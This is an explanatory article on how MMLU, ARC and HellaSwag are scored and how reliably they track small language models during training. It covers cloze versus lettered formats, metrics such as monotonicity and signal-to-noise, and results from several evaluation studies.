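# How reliably MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag track a small language model during training

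## What MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag ask and how a language model is scored on them

MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag are multiple-choice tests for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each question has a few possible answers, nearly always four, and a computer can mark the result without human judgement. Researchers published the tests between 2018 and 2020 to compare finished systems. Developers now also run them repeatedly during training to see whether a model is improving and which of two training methods works better. This is difficult with small models because the score of a model with fewer than about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), or of a larger model early in its training, can be about what random guessing would give, or can change for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned.

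A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given some text, the model estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training runs the model over billions or trillions of tokens and adjusts its parameters to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. A model with only this training is a base model. Chatbots get further training in following instructions. During training, the team periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Testing successive checkpoints gives a curve of scores over the course of training.

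### The questions

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) covers knowledge that people have to study to acquire. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, using questions that university students had collected by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam. Its 57 subjects run from elementary mathematics to law and professional medicine. One question is how many numbers there are in the list 25, 26 and so on up to 100, with the choices 75, 76 (the correct answer), 22 and 23. The released test set has 14,042 questions, slightly fewer than the 14,079 reported in the paper. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5% right, and the paper gives expert performance as about 90%. Many small models score in the thirties, which is close to what a member of the public would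 get.

ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, consists of school science questions that examiners wrote for pupils aged roughly 8 to 13. (The ARC-AGI puzzles are a different benchmark.) Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering*, split the questions into two sets using two simple programs. One program searched a large collection of web text for a sentence that contained both the question and an answer. The other picked the answer whose words turned up unusually often near the words of the question. Questions that both programs got wrong went into ARC-Challenge, and the rest went into ARC-Easy. "Which property of air does a barometer measure?" is in the Easy set because many web pages state that barometers measure air pressure. One Challenge question asks which property of a mineral can be seen just by looking, with the options luster, mass, weight and hardness.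 The second program wrongly picked hardness because that word often appears near "mineral". The test portions hold 2,376 Easy and 1,172 Challenge questions, a few of which have three or five options instead of four.

HellaSwag tests everyday common sense by having a model finish a passage. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) took the passages from video captions and from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. In one example, a bearded man talks to the camera and pulls faces. In the true ending, he holds up a razor and starts shaving. In one of the false endings, he eats food on a ladder while still talking.

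A language model wrote those false endings, and a filtering procedure picked out the ones that were hardest for a machine to spot. The researchers trained a classifier, a version of Google's BERT, to tell real endings from generated ones on one part of the data. On the rest, they replaced the false endings that the classifier caught easily with new ones. They repeated this with fresh random splits until the classifier's accuracy stopped falling. Human workers then rejected any generated ending that seemed realistic. People scored 95.6% on the resulting questions, and the best model of the time scored 47.3%. Teams usually test models on the 10,042 questions of the validation set.

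### How a probability becomes a score

ARC and HellaSwag were designed for systems that would first train on sample questions of the same kind. Scoring a base model directly, without such training, became common practice after OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team's widely used testing program calculates the scores.

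Take the barometer question. The prompt is the question followed by "Answer:", and the four candidates are speed, pressure, humidity and temperature. The program joins the prompt to one candidate and runs the model over the joined text. One pass yields the model's prediction at every position, so the program can read off the probability of each token in the candidate, given everything before that token. It takes the logarithm of each probability and adds the logarithms up. The sum is the log-likelihood of the candidate:

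log P(answer | prompt) = log p(token 1 | prompt) + log p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities, without the tiny numbers that multiplication would produce. A probability is never more than 1, so a log-likelihood is never above 0, and the candidate closest to 0 is the most probable. With invented numbers, and supposing that the model's vocabulary splits "humidity" into two tokens, the calculation might come out like this:

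| Candidate | Probability of each token | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| speed | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| pressure | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| humidity | 0.07, then 0.90 | −2.76 |
| temperature | 0.12 | −2.12 |

"Pressure" has the highest log-likelihood, so the program records it as the model's answer and marks the question correct. The four candidates together have only about 40% of the probability, and the program ignores the rest, which is spread over other continuations such as "the" or "air". A model can therefore get the question right even if "pressure" is not the word it would have written.

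The prompt format and the adjustment for answer length matter a great deal when scoring small models. The example uses the cloze format, in which the prompt leaves out the options and the program scores the full text of each answer. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the program compares only the probabilities of the four letters. In the cloze format, a longer answer's score sums more negative terms, so many teams divide each score by the answer's length before comparing them.

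Accuracy is the share of questions that the program marks correct. A checkpoint with 1,500 right answers on ARC-Easy scores 1,500 / 2,376, or 63.1%. For MMLU, a team can average over all the questions or score each of the 57 subjects and average those scores. Biderman and colleagues favour averaging over questions and warn that the choice can shift the result by several percentage points. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a documented standard for running such tests, averages over subjects and reports that the choice generally makes little difference. Either method works for following a model during training, as long as the team uses the same one throughout.

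The chance level on four-option questions is 25%, the average score from random guessing. A model that has learned nothing useful will score near this level but rarely exactly on it, because the number of lucky guesses varies on a limited set of questions.

### Why teams do not simply let the model write its answer

Free-text answers are hard to mark automatically. Asked what a barometer measures, a model might write "pressure", "air pressure" or "how hard the atmosphere pushes down", and a program has to recognise that these are the same answer. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem, since the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models. Multiple choice avoids the problem by fixing the possible answers in advance.

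Base models are trained to continue text, so after an exam question they may write another exam question or ramble. Log-likelihoods can still rank these models, because the calculation needs only the probabilities, not a well-formed reply. However, Biderman and colleagues point out that written answers are closer to how people use a finished model, and a high log-likelihood score doesn't guarantee good writing. But early in training there is often little good writing to measure. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, a 2025 account of how the company built its 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, describes free-form generation as usually too hard to be useful in short trial runs.

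Log-likelihood scoring also uses no random sampling, so scoring the same checkpoint twice should give the same result, although changing the graphics card or batch size can occasionally flip a near-tie between answers.

### Why small-model teams still use tests that large models have outgrown

For the strongest models these tests are nearly used up. For a small model they are still hard, as these accuracies from Gu and colleagues show, in percent:

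| Test | Pythia-1B | OLMo-1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 63.4 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 97.7 |
| HellaSwag | 48.0 | 65.2 | 78.9 | 89.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 31.4 | 38.6 | 54.2 | 93.7 |
| MMLU | 31.1 | 33.4 | 46.2 | 79.8 |

The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Gu and colleagues ran every model in both the cloze and the lettered format and kept the better score, so the figures slightly overstate each model's performance. Llama 3 70B dates from 2024, and newer models score higher. The two 1-billion-parameter models still have a lot of room to improve, though on MMLU they score only six to eight points above chance.

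Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token on average. Tracking it takes no extra computation, and Hugging Face considers it good enough for many decisions about a model's architecture. But it is unreliable for comparing runs trained on different data. Training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on ordinary web pages because Wikipedia's next token is easier to predict, but the resulting model is not necessarily more capable. Losses are also not comparable when two runs split text into tokens differently, and the average can hide a change that affects only one ability. For its trial runs, Hugging Face therefore scores checkpoints on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and several similar tests, all in the cloze format. It ran more than 100 trials for SmolLM3, which together with debugging used 161,280 GPU hours, compared with 276,480 for the main training run.

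### Following one run and choosing between two

Teams use these scores to follow a single run over time and to choose between recipes (combinations of training data, architecture and settings). In a single run, the team wants the score to climb steadily as the model sees more text, so that a plateau or a drop is a reason to look for a bug. To choose a recipe, the team briefly trains a small model on each one, compares the scores, and uses the best recipe for the full training run. For this comparison, the gap between two models' scores needs to be large relative to the normal variation in each score.

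A test can give smooth scores as a model trains and still fail to distinguish one model from another. According to *Signal and Noise* (2025), HellaSwag scores vary little from one checkpoint to the next but also differ little between models, while ARC-Challenge scores fluctuate more but do separate models. Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition*, a contest to design better tests for early training. They trained a small model twice, once on web pages alone and once on a mixture rich in educational text, code and mathematics. HellaSwag had the smoothest learning curves among their leading tests, yet the two models scored about the same on it. On a cloze version of MMLU, the model trained on the richer mixture scored well ahead. Someone who looked only at HellaSwag would have wrongly concluded that the choice of data made no difference.

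*Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which trained a small Hindi model, kept HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU among its tests because their scores rose smoothly with training. This is good evidence that the tests can track a model's progress during training, but it does not show that they would have picked the better of two Hindi training recipes.

### Stuck at chance, or moving for the wrong reasons

A score can fail for either purpose in two ways. The first is that it stays at chance while the model is learning. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 models of 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored near chance on MMLU, at 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%. Yagoubi and colleagues similarly found that standard MMLU scores were mostly noise for models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters over their first 200 billion tokens. Only one of the 3-billion-parameter models rose clearly above the noise, at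 around 180 billion tokens.

A model can score at chance because of the question format, even when it knows many of the answers. Biderman and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter base model, scored 72.4% on ARC-Easy in the cloze format but 26.5%, close to chance, in the lettered one. They write that if the lettered format had been the custom at the time, the model's developers might have blamed the training data and wasted many hours of staff and computer time on the wrong problem. *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC*, the Technology Innovation Institute's retrospective on the competition, also attributes small models' chance scores to how the questions are asked. Format can't explain every wrong answer, since a model trained on little text does lack many facts, but it is the first thing to rule out.

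The second failure is a score that changes for reasons unrelated to the model's learning. Gu and colleagues collected published ARC-Challenge results for Llama 2 7B from six sources and found scores from 43.2% to 53.7%. The model was the same, but the sources differed in the format, the number of solved examples before each question and the correction for answer length. Training also adds variation, since two runs of one recipe will differ if they start from different random parameters or see the data in a different order. Flaws in the tests, such as a question with the wrong answer marked as correct, can also affect scores.

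The choice of scoring method can reverse the decision in a comparison between training recipes. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored six Norwegian models on a set of Norwegian tests in two reasonable ways. The models had 2 billion parameters each and differed only in their training text. The two rankings were largely reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical and −1 exactly opposite. The model trained on a web collection called MADLAD-400 came first under one method and last under the other. Two models trained on machine-translated text went from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

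## How to test whether a benchmark tracks training

When two reasonable ways of scoring disagree about which model is best, the final scores don't show which to trust. Researchers therefore test the benchmark itself by running it on many checkpoints of several models. They arrange the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each checkpoint, and calculate whether the scores behave as a useful measurement should.

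Hugging Face chooses the tests for its trial runs by four properties. Scores should rise as training proceeds, stay well above what guessing would give, keep competing models in a stable order, and have little random variation. *FineWeb2* (2025), its report on preparing web text in many languages for training, expresses these properties as formulas. Hugging Face dropped SocialIQA, a test about everyday social situations, from its trials because the scores were too noisy.

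It also recommends running the testing program on published models before the other four checks, to confirm that it reproduces their published scores. A faulty program can still produce a smooth curve, so those four checks might not reveal the fault.

### Monotonicity

Suppose a team tests five evenly spaced checkpoints on a four-option benchmark and gets 25, 27, 26, 30 and 33% (invented numbers). The score rises, with one dip. Monotonicity measures how close the curve comes to rising at every step. The usual formula is Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each score with its rank and compares the ranks with the order of the checkpoints:

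| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 25 | 27 | 26 | 30 | 33 |
| Rank of the score | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Difference d | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

With n checkpoints, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9

A value of 1 means the score rose every time, 0 means it had no consistent relation to training, and −1 means it fell every time. With several models, researchers calculate the value for each and average the results.

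Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, used Kendall's rank correlation instead, which counts pairs. Five checkpoints form ten pairs. In nine of them the later checkpoint has the higher score, and in one (27 followed by 26) it has the lower score. Kendall's value is the difference divided by the total:

τ = (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8

The same curve gets 0.9 under one formula and 0.8 under the other, so readers should check which formula each study used before comparing figures across studies.

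Both formulas use only the order of the scores, so a model that rises from 25.0% to 25.4% without ever falling gets a perfect 1, although it may have learned almost nothing that the test can detect.

### Distance from chance

A second measure catches that case by asking how far the score has moved from guessing, relative to how much it wobbles. Qian and colleagues call it non-randomness:

distance from chance = (best final score − chance level) / noise

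They estimate the noise by taking the standard deviation of each model's last five scores and averaging it over the models. The standard deviation describes how far a set of numbers typically lies from its own average. For the five invented scores, the average is 28.2 and the standard deviation is 3.27, so

distance from chance = (33 − 25) / 3.27 = 2.4

The 3.27 overstates the noise because it also reflects the eight points the model gained by learning over those five checkpoints. A model that rose steadily through 25, 27, 29, 31 and 33 would have a standard deviation of 3.16 and a distance of 2.5, which is hardly better. If the team fits a straight line through the original scores and measures only the scatter around it, the noise falls to about 1.5 points and the distance more than doubles, to 5.4.

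The estimate therefore penalises a benchmark on which models are improving quickly. This distortion is worst in short runs. Qian and colleagues had 11 checkpoints per model, so the last five were nearly half of the run. The distortion is small at the end of a long run, when scores have almost stopped rising.

Trying several prompt wordings and keeping the best score each time can also inflate the numerator, because even a guessing model will tend to score above 25% while the formula still subtracts 25. Qian and colleagues found that this inflation accounted for part of the high values they got by taking the best of several prompts.

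### Ranking consistency

Monotonicity and distance from chance describe how models' scores change during training. A team choosing between recipes also needs the ranking of the models to stay stable. Ranking consistency measures this by using Kendall's formula to compare the models' rankings at each pair of consecutive checkpoints, then averaging the results over the run.

ranking consistency = average of τ(ranking at checkpoint t, ranking at checkpoint t + 1)

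Four models form six pairs. If two neighbours in the ranking swap places between checkpoints, one pair flips and the other five keep their order, so Kendall's τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Early rankings are close to random, so *FineWeb2* uses only the second half of training, and Qian and colleagues also leave out the early part.

*FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of Finnish tests, used this measure to screen its tasks. It considers a task with a value near or below zero unreliable for early decisions, which is sensible. It also treats a value near 1 as proof that early rankings predict later ones, which goes too far because the formula compares only neighbouring checkpoints. For example, ten models form 45 pairs. If one pair swaps places from each checkpoint to the next, every comparison gives τ = (44 − 1) / 45 = 0.96, yet the order could reverse completely after 45 swaps. It is safer to compare each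 later ranking with one fixed early ranking.

A low value is ambiguous as well. Two models that are equally good will keep swapping places on any benchmark, however well made.

### Signal-to-noise ratio

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the differences between models with the random movement of a single model. The version that matters most for choosing a recipe comes from the Allen Institute for AI's *Signal and Noise*:

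signal = (highest final score − lowest final score) / average final score

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few scores / their average

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

Suppose that 25 models finish training with scores from 30% to 36%, averaging 33%. The signal is the range divided by the average, 6 / 33 = 0.18. If the last few scores of a typical model average 33% with a standard deviation of half a point, the noise is 0.5 / 33 = 0.015. The ratio of signal to noise is 12, so the gap between the best and worst models is twelve times the standard deviation. Dividing by the averages lets researchers compare tests with different scales.

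The signal depends entirely on the two most extreme models, so one failed run could make a benchmark seem good at telling models apart. The researchers tried about 20 other measures of spread, including some less sensitive to outliers, and several worked nearly as well.

A benchmark's noise can be estimated from the end of a single training run, which takes less compute than repeating the run with different random starts. A check of this shortcut used 20 models of 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting parameters and ten with the training data in a different order. The benchmarks whose scores jumped most between checkpoints also varied most between runs, so a single run is a fair guide to which benchmarks are noisy.

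A reliable noise estimate needs enough checkpoints. The researchers measured the noise across 30 late checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model, then recalculated it from smaller subsets. With five checkpoints, the estimate came within 20% of the 30-checkpoint value only 39% of the time for HellaSwag and 44% of the time for ARC-Challenge, so five are clearly too few for more than a rough idea. With 20 checkpoints, the figures were 97% and 98%, though these are somewhat inflated because any 20 of the 30 checkpoints overlap heavily with the full set.

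Other researchers use the same name for a different quantity. Madaan and colleagues divide a model's average score by the standard deviation across runs with different random starts, and *FineWeb2* does much the same. This ratio measures how repeatable a score is, so a test can do well on it without separating any two models. For example, the ordinary lettered version of MMLU gets a ratio of 52, although the models averaged 25.9%, which is almost pure guessing.

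### Four studies and what each can answer

Most of the evidence on how to evaluate small models comes from four studies. Each study varied a different factor, which limits what we can conclude from it.

Madaan and colleagues measured how much benchmark scores vary between models that differ only in their random starting parameters. They trained ten models of 7 billion parameters on the same data in the same order, for 210 billion tokens each, and saved 21 checkpoints of each model. They scored these on 13 benchmarks and added several dozen finished models for comparison. The design is good for measuring random variation and monotonicity. Because all ten models had the same recipe, it can't show whether a benchmark would distinguish a good recipe from a bad one.

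*Signal and Noise*, published in August 2025, was designed around that choice. It uses models trained on 25 text corpora, at several sizes per corpus from 60 million to about 1 billion parameters. The researchers scored the models on 30 benchmarks and measured how often the small models ranked two corpora in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models did. Across benchmarks, this agreement correlated strongly with the signal-to-noise ratio (0.79), while the signal alone and the noise alone predicted it poorly. This is the best evidence that any of the four measures helps with real decisions. The finding is about corpora, and the ratio may be less useful for comparing architectures.

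The NeurIPS 2025 early-training competition, run by the Technology Innovation Institute, asked outside teams to design better tests. The organisers trained models of 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, each in a deep version with more layers and a wide version with larger ones. Participants received checkpoints up to 200 billion tokens. The organisers kept the later ones, up to 1 trillion tokens, hidden so that nobody could tune a test to them. Twelve teams got at least one entry accepted, and the organisers published their retrospective in April 2026. Each entry received a score:

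score = 0.5 × signal quality + 0.1 × ranking consistency + 0.4 × scientific compliance

Signal quality is the average of Spearman's monotonicity, with negative values set to zero, and autocorrelation strength. Autocorrelation strength is based on the correlations between the series of scores and the same series shifted by one checkpoint, then two, and so on up to a quarter of the run. It is high when neighbouring scores are similar.

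To measure ranking consistency, the organisers noted which of the two versions at each size had the higher average score between 100 and 200 billion tokens, then counted the share of later checkpoints at which that version was still ahead. On a cloze version of MMLU, the share was 100% for the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter pairs and 51% for the 1-billion-parameter pair. The 51% could mean that the test is noisy or that the two models are about equally good, and this measure doesn't separate the two possibilities.

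Scientific compliance measures how far the model trained on the richer mixture outscores the one trained on web pages alone. Both models have 1 billion parameters. The score is the average lead, adjusted for the difficulty of the test, with a minimum of zero.

Qian and colleagues held the models fixed and varied the way of testing them. They used 26 models of 2 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. Within a language, the models differed only in their training text. The researchers ran 80 tasks and varied eight choices:

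- the number of solved examples
- the prompt wording
- the format of the question
- the correction for answer length or common wording
- the use of accuracy or a probability as the score
- the rescaling of scores between tasks
- the way of averaging over tasks
- for tasks with written answers, the way the model picks its words

There were 1,488 combinations for multiple-choice tasks. Each was scored on monotonicity, distance from chance and ranking consistency. The combinations were then ranked on each measure, and the three ranks were averaged with equal weight.

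Qian and colleagues also repeated the analysis on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Three models form three pairs, so a score comparing two rankings can take only four values, and the researchers call these results suggestive. Most of the tasks were not the English versions of MMLU, ARC or HellaSwag, so the study is better evidence about how to set up a test than about which of these three to use.

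### HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU compared

The table below combines results from three of the studies. Monotonicity comes from Madaan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter runs, and signal quality and scientific compliance come from Yagoubi and colleagues' competition proposal. Both signal-to-noise columns come from *Signal and Noise* and are calculated from accuracy. One is for 1-billion-parameter models trained on the 25 corpora. The other is for published open models trained with about as much computation as it takes to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens.

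| Test | Monotonicity | Signal quality | Scientific compliance | Signal-to-noise, 25 corpora | Signal-to-noise, open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | not tested | 0.83 | 0.39 | 21.0 | 7.9 |
| HellaSwag | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 11.8 | 39.8 |
| MMLU | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 9.8 | 14.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.88 | not tested | not tested | 6.6 | 9.4 |

The first three figures for MMLU are for the cloze format. In the lettered format, its monotonicity was only 0.09.

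HellaSwag has the smoothest curves. It had the highest signal quality and the highest ranking consistency (0.94) of the existing benchmarks the competition organisers tried, and its curves for the 0.5-, 1- and 3-billion-parameter models are clearly separated. It is an excellent choice for monitoring a single run.

HellaSwag is much worse at comparing training data, as its compliance score of zero shows. Its questions are about everyday events, so there is no reason to expect models trained on scientific text to score higher on it. The organisers designed the compliance score to exclude such tests, and without it HellaSwag would have finished ahead of MMLU. HellaSwag's scores for the 25 corpora in *Signal and Noise* were also close together.

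On ARC-Challenge, the scores for the 25 corpora are well spread out, but each score varies between checkpoints. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, the highest and lowest accuracy differed by 1.7 percentage points, or about 20 of the 1,172 questions. A one-point difference between two recipes at a single checkpoint could easily disappear at the next.

ARC-Easy looks like the best of these benchmarks for choosing a corpus with small models. It had the highest signal-to-noise ratio across the 25 corpora, and it came second in the competition proposal, behind the cloze version of MMLU. This is probably in part because small models already answer many of its questions correctly, so there is more for better data to improve. It also has twice as many questions as ARC-Challenge, so its average score is less noisy.

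HellaSwag's signal-to-noise ratio of 11.8 is higher than ARC-Challenge's 6.6 mainly because its noise is so small, and a ratio can be large even when the signal is small. When the researchers checked actual decisions, small models ranked pairs of corpora correctly less often on HellaSwag than on ARC-Challenge. Higher ratios correlate with better decisions across many benchmarks, but HellaSwag accuracy is one of the exceptions.

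The order also depends on which models the researchers compare. Among the open models, HellaSwag moves to first and ARC-Easy drops to last of the four. Those models come from different developers and differ in architecture and training as well as data, and their HellaSwag scores vary widely. No benchmark has a single signal-to-noise ratio, so a team that wants to compare corpora should calculate the ratio on models that differ in their corpora.

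A benchmark used to choose between two training recipes must therefore produce a smooth curve, distinguish between models of the kind being compared, and cover what the recipes are meant to improve.

### Regular scores and valid scores

A more basic objection to all four measures is that they reward scores that behave regularly without checking whether those scores reflect the ability the benchmark is supposed to test. For example, a "benchmark" that only reported how many tokens a model had been trained on would have a monotonicity of exactly 1.

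Real tests can have a milder form of this problem. SciQ is a set of science questions that come with a supporting passage. It ranked third among the existing benchmarks in the competition proposal, with a signal quality of 0.85, but in 82% of its questions the correct answer appears word for word in the prompt. A model may improve steadily on SciQ partly because it gets better at picking out words it has just read. The organisers noticed this and checked all submissions for the same flaw.

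Optimising a test for these measures can also change what it tests. One winning team, Morai, kept only the half of the MMLU questions on which the models' probability for the correct answer had grown most during training. The overall score rose from 0.72 to 0.80. Some of that gain is circular, because the team chose the questions for their rising curves. The gain in scientific compliance, from 0.4 to 0.6, is more impressive because the team didn't select for it directly. But the team found that its filter tended to remove questions with longer answers, so the new test no longer covers quite the same material as MMLU.

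Qian and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the best way to evaluate a model during pretraining. They also note that a setup can do well on all three of their measures while testing a narrow skill or missing differences in data that matter later. They present their recommendations as ways to get an informative signal, which may not be the most valid measure of a model's quality.

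*Signal and Noise* checks whether small and larger models rank corpora in the same order on the same benchmark. A benchmark that measures the wrong thing consistently at both sizes will still pass.

The competition's compliance score is the closest these studies come to a test of validity, because it measures whether a benchmark separates two models that ought to differ. Any team can do the same by training one of two models on data that it has good reason to think is better. The score can still mislead. The lettered version of MMLU got a compliance score of 0.40, slightly above the cloze version's 0.38, although the lettered version's signal quality was only 0.29 and most of its curves were noise. The adjustment for difficulty may have magnified a small gap between two models near chance. It is safer to compare the plain difference in percentage points with how much each model's score moves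 between checkpoints.

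## Lettered options or full answer text

A team setting up one of these tests has to decide whether the model will see the possible answers. For a small model, this choice alone can move the MMLU score from chance to well above it. Besides the lettered and cloze formats, some teams use a hybrid, which shows the options without letters and scores the full text of each one. The table shows the barometer question from ARC-Easy in all three formats. In a real prompt, each option has its own line, and a few solved examples in the same format usually come first.

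| Format | Prompt | Texts the program scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lettered | Question: Which property of air does a barometer measure? A. speed B. pressure C. humidity D. temperature Answer: | A, B, C, D |
| Cloze | Question: Which property of air does a barometer measure? Answer: | speed, pressure, humidity, temperature |
| Hybrid | Question: Which property of air does a barometer measure? - speed - pressure - humidity - temperature Answer: | speed, pressure, humidity, temperature |

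### What each format demands of the model

In the lettered format, the model has to read four options, identify the right one, and then give a high probability to its letter. The last step is trivial for a person, but a base model has only learned to continue text, so it has to learn how option letters are used from whatever quizzes, lists and computer code its training data contained.

Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call the ability to match each letter to its option symbol binding. To measure it, they ask a model the same question with the options in every possible order (24 orders for four options). The score is the share of orders in which the model chooses its most frequent answer. A model that always matches letters to options correctly scores 100%, even if its answer is wrong. Always picking A gives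 a score of 25%, because each answer appears beside that letter in 6 of the 24 orders. GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) scored close to 25% on 100 questions from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

A model can get much better at symbol binding without learning many new facts. OpenAI made Codex by training GPT-3 further on Python code, which contains little school science. On all 500 OpenBookQA questions, the best cloze score was 57.4% for GPT-3 and 65.6% for Codex, while the lettered score doubled from 41.4% to 83.0%. Robinson and colleagues suggest that code helps because programs constantly refer to list items by name or position. But CodeParrot, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on code, did no better than GPT-2, so code doesn't seem to be enough for a model that small.

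Tokenization can make lettered options needlessly difficult, because most models use different tokens for a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space. Gu and colleagues therefore put a space before each option letter, so that the "B" in the list and the "B" after "Answer:" are the same token.

The cloze format requires only next-token prediction, which is what a base model is trained to do. It takes more computing because the model runs once for each answer, or four times per question, while the lettered format needs one run.

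Cloze also can't handle some questions properly, because the model scores each option without seeing the others. The option "none of the above" then has nothing to refer to, and each option for "Which of these statements is true?" is scored on how naturally it follows the question. The program compares these scores, which depend on how ordinary the wording is as well as on whether the answer is right. Robinson and colleagues give the example of a question about which quotation comes from *Macbeth*. Shakespeare's phrasing is unusual, so the correct quotation may get a lower probability than a plainer wrong one. Unlike lettered scores, cloze and hybrid scores also need the correction for answer length.

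The hybrid format shows the model all the options, so "none of the above" makes sense again, and the model doesn't have to answer with a letter. It still needs one run per option, and there is much less evidence about it than about the other two formats.

### The same models scored both ways

The clearest comparison comes from the ten 7-billion-parameter models that Madaan and colleagues trained with different random starting parameters. The researchers scored every checkpoint on the 14,042 MMLU questions in the lettered format and again in the cloze format. In the cloze version, the solved examples also showed only the text of the correct answer. These are the results after 210 billion training tokens:

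| | Lettered MMLU | Cloze MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 25.86% | 37.47% |
| Monotonicity | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Standard deviation between the ten models, averaged over training | 0.57 points | 0.22 points |

Both columns use the same models, questions and training. In the lettered format, the models were guessing, and their scores fluctuated between checkpoints. In the cloze format, they got about 1,600 more questions right, and their scores rose with almost no dips.

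The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter model from scratch to see what happens later in training. Its lettered score stayed low until about 800 billion tokens, then jumped above its cloze score. Finished large models also score higher in the lettered format. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 78.7%, compared with 60.6% in the cloze format.

Across 70 models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.92. Madaan and colleagues conclude that cloze scores are a good guide to how models will eventually do on the standard lettered test, and they recommend cloze for comparing training recipes. The recommendation is sound for early training, but the correlation supports it less than it seems to, because the models ranged from 0.5 billion to 236 billion parameters and almost any sensible test would put most of them in roughly the right order. A team choosing a recipe has to distinguish between models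 that perform similarly.

The results of Gu and colleagues show how the formats can disagree about models of similar strength. They ran 15 base models in both formats with five solved examples. Each cell below gives the lettered score and then the cloze score, in percent:

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 26.6 / 33.4 | 25.3 / 38.6 | 24.6 / 65.2 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 40.4 / 37.1 | 50.6 / 47.3 | 52.4 / 70.3 |
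| Falcon-7B | 28.0 / 42.1 | 27.2 / 49.7 | 27.7 / 79.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 28.3 / 40.5 | 27.2 / 46.4 | 25.0 / 78.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.2 / 44.4 | 52.6 / 54.2 | 41.4 / 78.9 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 54.4 / 42.4 | 66.9 / 51.2 | 50.0 / 80.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.8 / 60.7 | 93.7 / 69.0 | 89.1 / 89.5 |

A model's size doesn't determine whether it can use lettered options. StableLM2, with 1.6 billion parameters, can handle the lettered format, while Falcon-7B, more than four times as large, scores close to chance in it. StableLM2 scores 12 points higher than Falcon-7B on lettered MMLU but 5 points lower on cloze MMLU, so most of the lettered gap comes from Falcon-7B's trouble with the format.

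Llama 2 7B and OLMo-7B-0424 can both use the lettered format, so an inability to use it doesn't explain why their ranking changes between formats. OLMo-7B-0424 leads by 8 points on lettered MMLU but trails by 2 points on cloze MMLU, and the ranking reverses in the same way on ARC-Challenge. We can't tell from these results which model knows more, because the lettered score may include some skill at taking multiple-choice tests, and the cloze score misses anything the model can work out only by comparing the options.

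The Allen Institute for AI announced OLMo-7B-0424, an updated version of its OLMo-7B, as a 24-point improvement on MMLU. In the runs above, it gained 26 points in the lettered format and less than 2 in the cloze format. This difference suggests that much of the gain came from using the lettered format better, so the lettered scores alone probably overstate how much more the new version learned about the 57 subjects.

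HellaSwag is the only one of the three tests on which every model in the table scores higher in the cloze format, though Llama 3 70B scores only 0.4 points higher. The format suits the task, which is to choose how a passage continues. In their cloze version of HellaSwag, Gu and colleagues leave out the words "Question:" and "Answer:" so the prompt reads like ordinary prose.

### Small models, and what changes as they grow

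Models from the past two years show the same pattern. Yagoubi and colleagues could rank the competition models by size using the cloze version of MMLU, although the same models' lettered curves were mostly noise. The cloze curves also separated the deep and wide versions of each size. The Technology Innovation Institute now considers lettered MMLU informative mainly for models above 1 billion parameters, and only after enough training.

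*IronLLM* (2026), a report on small models for robots and similar devices, compares two training runs on MMLU and two Chinese exam benchmarks, CMMLU and C-Eval. The cloze curves were smooth and stayed apart. The lettered curves hovered near 25% and kept crossing, so which run looked better depended on the checkpoint.

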